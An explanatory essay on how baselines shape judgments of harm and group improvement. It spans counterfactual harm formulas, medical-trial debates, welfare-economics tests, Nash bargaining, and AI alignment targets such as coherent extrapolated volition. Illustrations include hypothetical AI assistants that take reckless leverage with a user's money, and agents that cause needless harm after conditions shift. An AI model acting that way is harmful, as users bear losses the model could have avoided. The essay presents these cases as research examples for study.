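Parfit kept the comparison but applied it to whole outcomes. Suppose the first child would have a well-being of 40 and the later child 80. If the girl does not wait, nobody is worse off, but the outcome is 40 points worse. The choice can then be wrong even though it harms nobody. This answer requires giving up the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and it requires a way to compare populations made up of different people.

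### Harm as a number

For decisions about people who already exist, Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They represent the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines each outcome from the agent's action, the circumstances and random factors. Keeping the random factors the same and changing the action gives the outcome that the same person would have had otherwise. For a patient's utility U, an action a and a default action ā, the expected harm and benefit are

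harm(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

benefit(a) = E[max(0, U(a) − U(ā))].

Their two treatments with equal survival rates show what the formula adds. Half the patients would survive untreated, 40% do not respond to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them. The three traits are independent of each other, so the patients divide as follows:

| | Survive either way | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Die either way |
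|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. For both treatments, the benefit minus the harm is 0.3, the gain in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected improvement on the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximizes expected improvement will therefore accept any amount of harm in exchange for an equal amount of benefit.

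Subtracting λ times the harm from the utility prevents this, and is different from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received.

- An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000.
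- An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never chooses the clever trade, however large the penalty. With a large enough penalty it cancels the investment, because it treats the ordinary movements of the market in the same way as losses it causes itself.
- An assistant that subtracts a penalty for harm chooses the clever trade once λ is above about 12, since the trade can never leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had left her investment alone.

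Richens and colleagues prove that no ordinary reward is safe in all conditions, even one designed to produce the same behavior by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. They call an objective factual if it scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome that occurred. For every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can cause an agent maximizing it to do needless harm, even if the agent is retrained after the change. Harm is needless if another action would have been at least as good for the user and less harmful. For example, if a new strain of the disease swapped the two treatments' effects, the extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would push the agent towards treatment 1, which would now kill people.

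The theorem requires only that the user's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes and not just on which action the agent takes. It proves that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. It also assumes that harm is defined by comparison with a default. An agent that maximizes utility minus λ times harm avoids needless harm after any change, but only if it has the correct causal model.

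Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to data from randomized trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose, and they took a dose of zero as the default. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day when harm had no extra weight and 17.3 milligrams when that weight, λ, was 100. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2% of the improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

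These are calculations, and the lower doses were not tested in patients. The harm figures also depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random variation is the same at every dose, which allows the model to predict how the same person would have done without the drug.

### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default too, but theirs is a level of utility and not an action. By their definition, an event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

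1. The person's actual utility is below the default level.
2. The event, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome in place of a better one.

They use Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, which allows some facts to keep their actual values while the event changes. They call the harm strict if the alternative event would not in fact have led to something even worse.

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit the stationary car in 8 seconds, but its rules allow Bob, the driver, 10 seconds to react. The self-driving car therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, and he is injured. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and let the default utility be 1.

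Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default, so the first condition holds. If we remove the collision with the fence but hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the obstacle, Bob is unhurt and his utility is 1. The second condition therefore holds too, and the car harmed Bob. But if the car had not steered into the fence, it would in fact have hit the obstacle, and his utility would have been 0. The harm was therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

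Bob could reply that the model leaves out an option. He claims that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle and escaped injury. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition identifies what the two sides disagree about, though it does not settle the dispute. The choice of default also matters, since with a default of 0.5 the car would not have harmed Bob at all. Beckers and colleagues think this flexibility is an advantage, because customs differ. A waiter who gets no tip has fallen below the default in the United States, but not in a European country where tips are not expected.

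They object that, on Richens and colleagues' account, the default action can never do harm. A doctor may prescribe the standard drug and trigger a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm on their account. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferred action, so someone who wants to know whether the drug was harmful should compare it with no treatment.

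Richens and colleagues object in turn that Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm is too broad. In one of their cases, a soldier is drowning while two snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. The definition allows a comparison with a case in which the officer attempts the rescue and the first sniper still holds fire, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

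Another objection is that even treatment 1 is harmful under a numerical version of the definition, which compares each outcome with the best that any available action could have achieved. Of the 20% of patients who die after receiving treatment 1, four in five are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived with it, so by this measure treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. This is the golf-club problem again, because failing to give the best treatment counts as harm when the baseline is the best alternative.

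### Can anyone observe the harm?

The difference between the two treatments depends on how many patients each one kills, which no trial can measure. A doctor can see that a treated patient died, but not whether the same patient would have lived without treatment. A trial of either treatment would find 50% survival without it and 80% with it. Those figures are consistent with the treatment killing anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients, because it might have killed none or all of those who died after receiving it.

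Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, conclude that these counterfactual quantities should play no part in treatment decisions. They consider a disease from which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Given only these rates, the probability that treatment harms a patient could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21. In their view, the right policy is still to treat every such patient, because any other policy would produce fewer recoveries, which they find hard to call ethical. They also doubt that there is a fact about what would have happened to an individual patient under a different decision, unless the universe is fully deterministic.

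Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define interventionist harm, an alternative that trials can measure. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. Neither of the two treatments is harmful by this standard, because survival is 80% with either and 50% without. Sarvet and Stensrud warn that when policy-makers optimize for counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die". Suppose a third treatment raises survival to 85% but kills 10%. With λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so an agent averse to harm prefers treatment 1, which scores 0.80. Using treatment 1 instead of the third treatment results in 5 more deaths per 100 patients.

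Supporters of counterfactual harm can accept this drawback on the grounds that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that nobody can ever check whether a policy based on this distinction achieved its aim. They endorse neither approach, but they think patients and policy-makers should know what each implies.

Critics have also argued that preferences about counterfactuals are incoherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond to an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The player's score is 1 for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed, and only ½ for surviving with the second when the first would have killed. If the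 guns are independent, the expected scores are

first gun: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

second gun: ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42.

The player therefore chooses the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues answer that these weights are absurd for roulette but could be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose a judge can either release people awaiting trial or demand cash bail. With the same probabilities as in roulette, 83% of those released and 86% of those on bail avoid another arrest. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the arrests that bail causes than to those it prevents.

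They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if each option is described by everything that could have happened, not just by what did happen. If the description includes only actual outcomes, the preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it does not make the quantities observable. The 14% and 12% in the bail example depend on assuming independence. The observed rates would be the same if everybody who would be arrested on bail would also be arrested after release, but then bail would cause no arrests and prevent them for only about 2% of people.

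Trial data are sufficient when a death caused and a death prevented have equal weight, because benefit minus harm is then the difference in survival. They are generally insufficient when harm has extra weight. Richens and colleagues note that one can still calculate an upper limit on the harm without knowing the causal model. This limit would be 0.2 for both treatments, so a cautious agent that used it could not tell treatment 1 from treatment 2.

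Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the counterfactual approach, propose narrowing the range by adding data from ordinary practice, where patients and doctors choose the treatment. Suppose a trial shows that 20% of patients die if everybody gets the treatment, but only 12% die when people choose for themselves. Then at least 8% of patients must survive because they avoid a treatment that would kill them. Such data could distinguish the two treatments. Treatment 1 kills nobody, and 20% of patients die with or without it, so its death rate could not fall below 20%, whatever people chose.

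In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the same data would help somebody who ignores counterfactuals. The data would show that the treatment raises the death rate among people who would not have chosen it, so doctors should not give it to them. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful if both use all the available information. Combining the data also requires that patients in the trial and in ordinary practice come from the same population, along with other conditions that Dawid and Senn believe almost never hold.

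### Inferring an AI's model of harm

A related question is whether an observer can find out how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the AI acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its current environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model. They define the counterfactual harm gap as the expected harm of a decision d relative to a default d₀, calculated from the AI's internal model. With Y = 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, it is

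Ω = E[max(0, Y(d₀) − Y(d))].

Let p₀ and p be the observed rates of good outcomes under the default and the decision. The definition implies that the gap lies between max(0, p₀ − p) and min(p₀, 1 − p). The formula printed in their theorem does not match this definition because it bounds the probability of a good outcome under both the default and the decision. For a medical AI that gives either of the two treatments, p₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, so the gap is between 0 and 0.2. The printed formula would give 0.3 to 0.5, which is impossible when only 20% of treated patients die.

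Two AI systems could therefore make the same decisions and predict the same death rates, even though the treatment kills nobody in one system's model and causes every death that follows it in the other's. Behavior is more informative about a system's model when a decision lowers the average result. If survival falls from 50% to 40%, any model that predicts both rates correctly must include a harm of at least 0.1.

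Bellot and colleagues found that an AI's behavior reveals less about fairness than about harm. They ask how much the AI's model predicts an outcome would change if a person had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. The answers consistent with the AI's behavior always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, meaning no change. So no amount of observed behavior of this kind can show that the AI's decisions are unfair according to its model, whereas a sufficiently bad average result can show that they are harmful according to its model.

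## When is a change an improvement for a whole group?

A change that affects many people usually leaves some of them better off and others worse off. Economists have tried to define improvement for a group without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Their strictest definition is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off than in the baseline. If Vᵢ measures how well off person i is, this means

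Vᵢ(outcome) ≥ Vᵢ(baseline) for everyone, with > for at least one person.

Few people object to a Pareto improvement, but a rule that forbids every other change is much more controversial. Suppose A has 90 and B has 10. A change to 95 and 10 is a Pareto improvement, but a change to 89 and 60 is not, because A loses 1. Going from 89/60 to 90/10 is not a Pareto improvement either, because B loses 50, so the test does not rank the two splits. The rule would still keep whichever split is the baseline. If the baseline is 90/10, the rule protects A's 90 even if A stole it.

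The rule also gives a veto to anyone who would lose from a change, and in a large group someone nearly always would. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of losing from a reform, the chance that nobody loses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Who holds a veto depends on the baseline. Suppose B has 10, which would fall to 5 without a reform and to 7 with it. B can block the reform if the baseline is the starting state, but has no reason to complain if the baseline is inaction.

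*Welfare economics*, a post on the blog Interfluidity, points out that even the classic argument for free trade fails the Pareto test, since cheap imports hurt some producers. The economist John Hicks feared that so much caution about harming anyone would lead to the "euthanasia of our science".

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

At the end of the 1930s, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests looser than Pareto's. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off than before. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. Suppose a trade reform brings importers 100 and costs farmers 60. The reform passes both tests even if the importers pay the farmers nothing and leave them 60 worse off. It would be a Pareto improvement if the importers paid the farmers 70, since both groups would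 then gain.

For this reason, economists also call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion the "potential Pareto improvement" test. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* stresses that the imagined payments consist of goods or money, not well-being, so economists can apply the test without comparing how much 60 means to a farmer with how much 100 means to an importer. But if nobody makes the payment, the farmers' loss is real, and the claim that the group is better off needs some other argument.

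A change can even pass the test while hurting everyone. In Lozada (2021), an economy that produces more goods passes Kaldor's test no matter who gets them. Suppose two people each have one unit of food and one of fuel, and each person's utility is the square root of their food plus the square root of their fuel, so each starts at 2. Production of both goods then rises by half, but one person gets all 3 units of food and the other gets all 3 units of fuel, so each falls to √3, or about 1.73. The change still passes because splitting the new total evenly would have put both at about 2.45.

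### Scitovsky's reversal

Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose A and B share two goods, g and h, and each values a bundle (g, h) at √g + √h.

| | A's goods | A's well-being | B's goods | B's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | (2, 0) | 1.41 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| State Y | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | 1.41 |
| Y's goods, redistributed | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
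| X's goods, redistributed | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |

A move from X to Y benefits B and hurts A. In Y, B could give A one unit of h, which would leave B at 1, as in X, and raise A to 2. If B gave 0.9 units instead, both would be strictly better off than in X, so the move to Y passes the test. A move back to X benefits A and hurts B. A could then give B one unit of g, which would leave A at 1, as in Y, and raise B to 2. The move back therefore passes too, and a government that followed the test would have grounds to switch between the two states forever.

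This happens because the test compares the best use of the new goods with the actual use of the old ones. In X, A has two units of g and no h, and would gladly trade. A and B could get the gain that the test attributes to the move by staying in X and splitting its goods evenly. Each would then have (1, 0.5) and a well-being of 1.71, which is better for both than X or Y.

Hicks's test rejects both moves. In X, A could bribe B with a unit of g not to go to Y, and in Y, B could bribe A with a unit of h not to go back. With these numbers, Kaldor's test always favors leaving the baseline, while Hicks's always favors staying.

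Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, which approves a change only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change does not. Neither the move from X to Y nor the move back passes this double test, so it leaves the two states unranked. Platts (1978) writes in *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that analysts consider the possibility of a reversal in theory but seldom in practice.

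The double test prevents a direct reversal, but it can still produce a cycle. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the test is not transitive, so Q can beat P and R can beat Q without R beating P. In a small example with four states, A cares only about g and B only about h, and each person's well-being equals the number of units they hold of the good they want.

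| State | Goods available (g, h) | Who holds them | A's well-being | B's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 3) | Each has the good they want | 1 | 3 |
| Q | (2, 4) | A has everything | 2 | 0 |
| R | (3, 1) | Each has the good they want | 3 | 1 |
| S | (4, 2) | B has everything | 0 | 2 |

- Q beats P, because Q's goods could give A 2 and B 4, while P's goods could never give A 2.
- R beats Q, because both people are better off in R, while Q's goods could never give A 3.
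- S beats R, because S's goods could give A 4 and B 2, while R's goods could never give B 2.
- P beats S, because both people are better off in P, while S's goods could never give B 3.

Four approved changes bring the two people back to where they started. The moves from Q to R and from S to P are actual Pareto improvements, while the other two depend on compensation that nobody gives. If A had given B the 4 units of h on reaching Q, B would have been at 4, and the move to R, where there is only one unit of h, would have failed the test. A series of actual Pareto improvements, each judged against the previous state, can never return to its starting point, because every step makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

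Economists disagree about how much this matters. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes the legal scholar Richard Markovits, who argued that the paradox invalidates the Kaldor-Hicks test. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, answer that reversals can occur only in very limited circumstances. The example with X and Y partly supports them, since it requires two people who fail to make an obvious trade.

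Schmitz and Zerbe also note that identifying the losers, measuring their losses and delivering the money can be expensive. If this costs the importers 45 in the trade example, they have only 55 left from their gain of 100 and can no longer pay the farmers 60. In 2012, Zerbe and Scott proposed dropping the compensation test and judging a whole portfolio of projects instead of each one separately. People who lose from one project may gain from others, so a portfolio can come closer to an actual Pareto improvement than any project in it. A portfolio will not help people who lose repeatedly, for example because they live where governments tend to build roads.

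### What people would pay and what they would accept

To apply a compensation test in practice, analysts express each person's gain or loss in money, using either of two baselines. The compensating variation is the sum that would return a person to their old level of well-being after the change. The equivalent variation is the sum that would bring them to the new level if the change did not happen. For an improvement, the compensating variation is the most the person would pay to get it, and the equivalent variation is the least they would accept to go without it. For a change that makes the person worse off, the compensating variation is the least they would accept to put up with it, and the equivalent variation is the most they would pay to avoid it.

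Suppose a resident has 100 in savings and a well-being of √savings, plus 2 if the local lake is clean. With a dirty lake the resident is at 10, and with a clean one at 12. The two amounts follow from

√(100 − c) + 2 = 10, so c = 36

√(100 + e) = 12, so e = 44.

A resident would pay up to 36 for a clean lake but would want at least 44 to give one up. If keeping the lake clean costs a factory 40, the result depends on whether the lake starts out clean. The resident cannot offer the factory enough to clean a dirty lake, and the factory cannot offer the resident enough to accept pollution of a clean one. Glick and Lozada link the Kaldor test to compensating variation and the Hicks test to equivalent variation. The cleanup fails the Kaldor test but passes the Hicks test.

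Adding up the sums for everyone affected gives a total for the whole group. In *Transport Benefits*, Morisugi (1983) recommends equivalent variation for transport projects and argues that a positive total is enough to pass the compensation test, as long as the test does not produce a cycle.

In the example, the gap between 36 and 44 arises only because money is worth less to the resident as savings grow. That effect should be negligible for a cheap object, but researchers have found large gaps there too. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students, whose median lowest selling price was $7.12. Students without a mug would pay a median of $2.87 for one. A third group, the choosers, also had no mug but could receive either a mug or money, and they valued the mug at $3.12. The sellers and the choosers had the same options, a mug or cash, and differed only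 in whether they already had the mug, so the experiment changed little besides the baseline.

In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt combined the results of 76 studies and found that, on average, people asked for slightly over three times as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it. The ratio was larger for environmental goods than for ordinary ones. Many economists attribute the gap to an endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because it is theirs. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that a large gap is also possible without this effect if nothing else can easily replace the good. His explanation therefore applies better to a lake than to a mug, which is easy to replace.

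### The baseline in official cost-benefit analysis

Government rules usually specify a baseline so that analysts don't each choose their own. In the United States, federal agencies follow Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003 and replaced in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office withdrew the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one. The White House list of the office's memoranda showed no further change to the circular through June 2026.

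The 2003 Circular instructs agencies to compare a rule with their best forecast of the world without it. This is an inaction baseline with the government as the agent. The forecast should account for how markets would develop, the effects of other rules and how far people would comply. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, the agency should consider reporting results against more than one. If a rule merely restates what a statute already requires, the Circular sets the baseline before the statute. Otherwise the analysis would show no costs or benefits, because the statute would have had the same effects without the rule.

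American law uses a similar baseline to decide what polluters owe for damage to nature. *Baseline* (2003), a presentation for officials who assess such damage, explains that the baseline is the condition the resource would be in today without the spill, which may differ from its condition just before the spill. Suppose a lake's condition was rated 100 before a spill, and discharges that the government had permitted would have lowered it to 80 by now. If the lake is now rated 50, the polluter has to make up for the 30 points below 80, not the full 50-point drop, and for the use that people lost in the meantime.

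A forecast of the world without a rule does not say whose gains should count for more. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies add up benefits and costs in dollars and describe separately who gains and who loses. The 2023 version had allowed them to give more weight to people with low incomes. It suggested a weight of

(income ÷ median income)⁻¹·⁴

so a dollar for somebody on half the median income would count as about $2.64. Consider a rule that costs people on the median income $100 million and brings $50 million to people on half of it. Without weights it has a net cost of $50 million. With them, the benefit counts as $132 million and the rule has a net benefit of $32 million.

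The difference is greatest for rules meant to move money from one group to another. The 2003 Circular treats such a transfer as neither a benefit nor a cost, since one side gains what the other loses. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that this ignores the goals behind tax and transfer rules. An analysis of a child benefit, for example, would count the paperwork costs but not the money that reaches the children. Leiserson and Bryant still want economic analysis of these rules, so that policymakers can judge whether the aims are worth the cost of compliance.

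### Paretotopia

Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses the present as the baseline for judging the future of AI. Drexler calls an outcome Paretotopian if almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off. He argues that AI could make such outcomes attractive even to rivals by multiplying the resources they compete for.

Suppose two countries each hold half of a total of 1 unit of resources, and the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. The table shows each country's change in value compared with today.

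| | An even split | 90% of the total | 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows by half | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| Total grows 1,000-fold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

With modest growth, a country that seizes a 90% share more than doubles its gain, and the other country ends up worse off than it is today. With 1,000-fold growth, seizing 90% adds less than a tenth to the gain, and even the country with 10% is far better off than it is now.

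This argument has a gap, because having 90% instead of half is worth the same 0.59 in both rows. Drexler acknowledges in a note that logarithmic value cannot by itself make the larger share less tempting. He replies that people judge from their current position, and that most would care more about doubling a salary of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million.

His other argument, that greed risks conflict, does not depend on this psychology. Suppose a country that tries for 90% and fails gets none of the growth and stays where it is today. With growth of half, the attempt is worth making if the chance of failure is below 59%. With 1,000-fold growth, the chance of failure has to be below 8%, because the country has much more to lose.

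As Drexler also notes, the result holds only if the parties face one large decision rather than a series of small ones. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings. If the countries divided each doubling separately, trying for 90% of the total at the first one would be worth a risk of up to 46%. AI companies and governments seem more likely to face many small decisions than a single agreement about everything, which weakens the case for expecting cooperation.

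The present is also an easy baseline to improve on when resources grow this much. A country that holds 0.5 today is no worse off with 0.05% of a total of 1,000, so nearly every division counts as an improvement for both countries, and they still have to choose one by negotiation or a principle of fairness. People who value power over others may count themselves worse off however rich they become, which Drexler regards as an unsolved problem. Adding "almost" to the objective removes their veto, but somebody then has to decide whose losses may be ignored.

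### An AI model as a set of gains and losses

A single AI model that serves many people raises the same question on a smaller scale, because they disagree about how it should answer. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a model by its effect on each person's welfare. Their baseline is a model that chooses between two possible answers by tossing a coin. They summarize the model's behavior in an "impact vector" ψ and calculate person n's welfare from it:

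ψ = E[α · (p − ½)]

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

Here α lists how the two answers to a question differ, and θₙ lists how much person n cares about each kind of difference. The probability that the model picks the first answer is p, and E averages over the questions people ask. If a person prefers the first answer by 4 points and the model picks it 90% of the time, the person's welfare from that question is 4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.6.

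Because welfare is a weighted sum of the entries in ψ, designers can look for the model with the highest total welfare among those that leave nobody below a chosen floor. A floor of 0 means nobody is worse off than with the coin toss. Suppose people ask two questions equally often. On the first question, A prefers the first answer by 12 points and B prefers the second by 8. On the second question, both prefer the same answer by 4.

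| | How often the model sides with A | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, B's preferences count one and a half times as much as A's.

They applied the method to 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models, estimating each person's preferences from those choices. The model with the highest total welfare left some people worse off than the coin toss did, and so did a model trained in the usual way, by pooling everybody's choices. A floor removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for most of this reduction, and everyone else would have gained if the calculation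 had excluded those people. This is a mild form of the Pareto veto, since a few people with unusual preferences can prevent the group from getting a model that suits almost everyone else.

A floor also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If B claims a preference of 10 points instead of the true 8, the model has to side with A only 70% of the time, and B's true welfare rises from 0 to 0.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that some voting rules give people no reason to misreport their preferences, but the proof does not cover floors.

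Their formulas also allow designers to replace the coin toss with another reference, such as the model people use now. The strictest version is the Pareto rule, under which nobody can be worse off than with the current model. A looser version requires some public spirit, measured by a number γ between 0 and 1. People accept a loss of up to γ/(1 − γ) times the gain in average welfare, so with γ = 0.2 a person would give up 1 point if the average rose by at least 4.

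With the current model as the baseline, the result depends on whom that model already favors. If it always sides with A, A starts at 4 and B at −1. Any change that helps B requires the model to side with A less often, so A can block it under the strict rule.

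## What is the baseline when several parties bargain over the gains?

In a negotiation, each party compares a proposed deal with what it would get if the talks failed. Game theorists call these no-deal payoffs the disagreement point. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash showed that a few conditions on a reasonable deal are enough to single one out. For example, the deal must waste nothing, and parties in identical positions must get the same. If a and b are the payoffs from the deal and a₀ and b₀ are the no-deal payoffs, Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes

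(a − a₀) × (b − b₀).

Suppose A and B can split 10 units if they agree, and their payoffs without a deal are a₀ and b₀. The surplus from agreeing is 10 − a₀ − b₀, and each party gets its no-deal payoff plus half of that surplus. If both no-deal payoffs are 0, each party gets 5. If A can credibly threaten to lower B's no-deal payoff to −4, the surplus grows to 14, so A gets 0 + 7 = 7 and B gets −4 + 7 = 3. A gains 2 units from being able to hurt B, although it has produced nothing and hurt nobody.

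### Investing in threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose the disagreement point. Each first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and then they bargain from the payoffs that those threats would produce. In the example, A's share is

a = (10 + a₀ − b₀) / 2,

so A gains from any threat that would hurt B more than it would hurt A. A threat that would cost A 1 and B 4 raises A's share from 5 to 6.5. If B makes the same threat in return, the no-deal payoffs are −5 and −5, and the split goes back to 5 each.

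Threats usually require preparation, such as building an army. If preparing one costs 0.5, whether or not anybody carries it out, the payoffs to A and B are:

| | B prepares no threat | B prepares a threat |
|---|---|---|
| A prepares no threat | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6 |
| A prepares a threat | 6, 3.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Each party does better by preparing a threat, whatever the other does, so both prepare and both end with 4.5 instead of 5. In Nash's model they lose nothing more, because they always reach a deal. Nash also assumes that something would force them to carry out their threats if they failed to reach one. Without that, B could ignore A's threat, since A would lose 1 by acting on it.

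### Baselines that leave threats out

The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) uses a baseline to distinguish threats from offers. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than the "expected" course of events, and an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. "Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. If an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favor, the proposal is an offer under the first meaning and a threat under the second. Nozick uses whichever course the recipient would prefer, which here is the one without beatings.

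This works well in the bargaining example if B would fall to −4 because A would burn B's crops. Morality requires A to leave the crops alone, so B's baseline is 0 and A and B get 5 each. But suppose B is at −4 because of an illness, and A owns the cure. B's baseline is again 0 if A has a duty to supply it; otherwise it is −4 and A gets 7. As with duty-based defaults for harm, the parties must first settle what they owe each other.

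John Rawls objected to using bargaining theory as a theory of fairness. In *A Theory of Justice*, he criticized an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each can hear the other. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, but Luke prefers silence. Luke would therefore lose more if talks failed, and Braithwaite's method gives Matthew 26 evenings of play to Luke's 17. Rawls replied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, and that the method lacked a morally acceptable status quo to start from. In his own theory, people choose principles without knowing their talents, tastes or position in society, so nobody knows of an advantage to exploit. That may show what would be fair, but it gives the real Matthew no reason to play less.

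### Bargaining over what an AI should do

Some proposals for very advanced AI include a negotiation of this kind. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. The AI would act only where most people's wishes would agree under those conditions.

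In one version, a delegate represents each person and the delegates negotiate. If they fail to agree, the wishes of one randomly chosen person decide everything. Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), compares this "random dictator" baseline with majority rule. Under majority rule, a 51% majority that agreed about everything, and would find it mildly pleasant to see the other 49% suffer, could order that suffering. Under the random dictator baseline, the majority has to make concessions, because a member of the minority might be chosen if negotiations fail.

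But the same baseline favors people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would use the AI to create a hell for everybody else. The other 99% agree on the best future, which they value at 1, and they value a future in which they get nothing at 0 and the hell at −100. Without a deal, they expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

The other 99% would therefore rather give the 1% the entire future to avoid being tortured than leave the choice to chance. These figures come from a note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023, in which he accepted Cederborg's objection as more than sufficient reason to reject the baseline. The 1% need not bluff or even bargain hard. As in Nash's model, they gain because the others have so much to lose, but here they sincerely want to do the harm.

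Suppose a fraction p of people want a future that is h times as bad for the others as the best future is good. The others will give up as much as p(1 + h) of the best future's value to avoid the lottery. A group that only wanted everything for itself would have h = 0 and could extract p, its share of the population, so a group that wants to do harm can extract an additional p × h because of that desire.

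One commenter on Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, thinks the problem is unlikely to matter because true fanatics are rare. If they were 0.1% of the population and h were still 100, they could extract about 10%, which is far less than everything but still a hundred times their share. Another commenter objects that human preferences are bounded, so h cannot grow without limit. This is a good reply to scenarios in which a few people win by imagining ever greater torments, but it does not remove the reward, since the 1% could extract 2% even with h = 1.

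The first commenter also suspects that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after enough reflection. If so, the delegates would have nothing to fear, but designers could not check this prediction about billions of people beforehand. Excluding fanatics from the negotiation would avoid relying on it. The commenter thinks this might be acceptable for such an unpopular group, but concedes that exclusions generally make it harder for people to agree on a goal for the AI.

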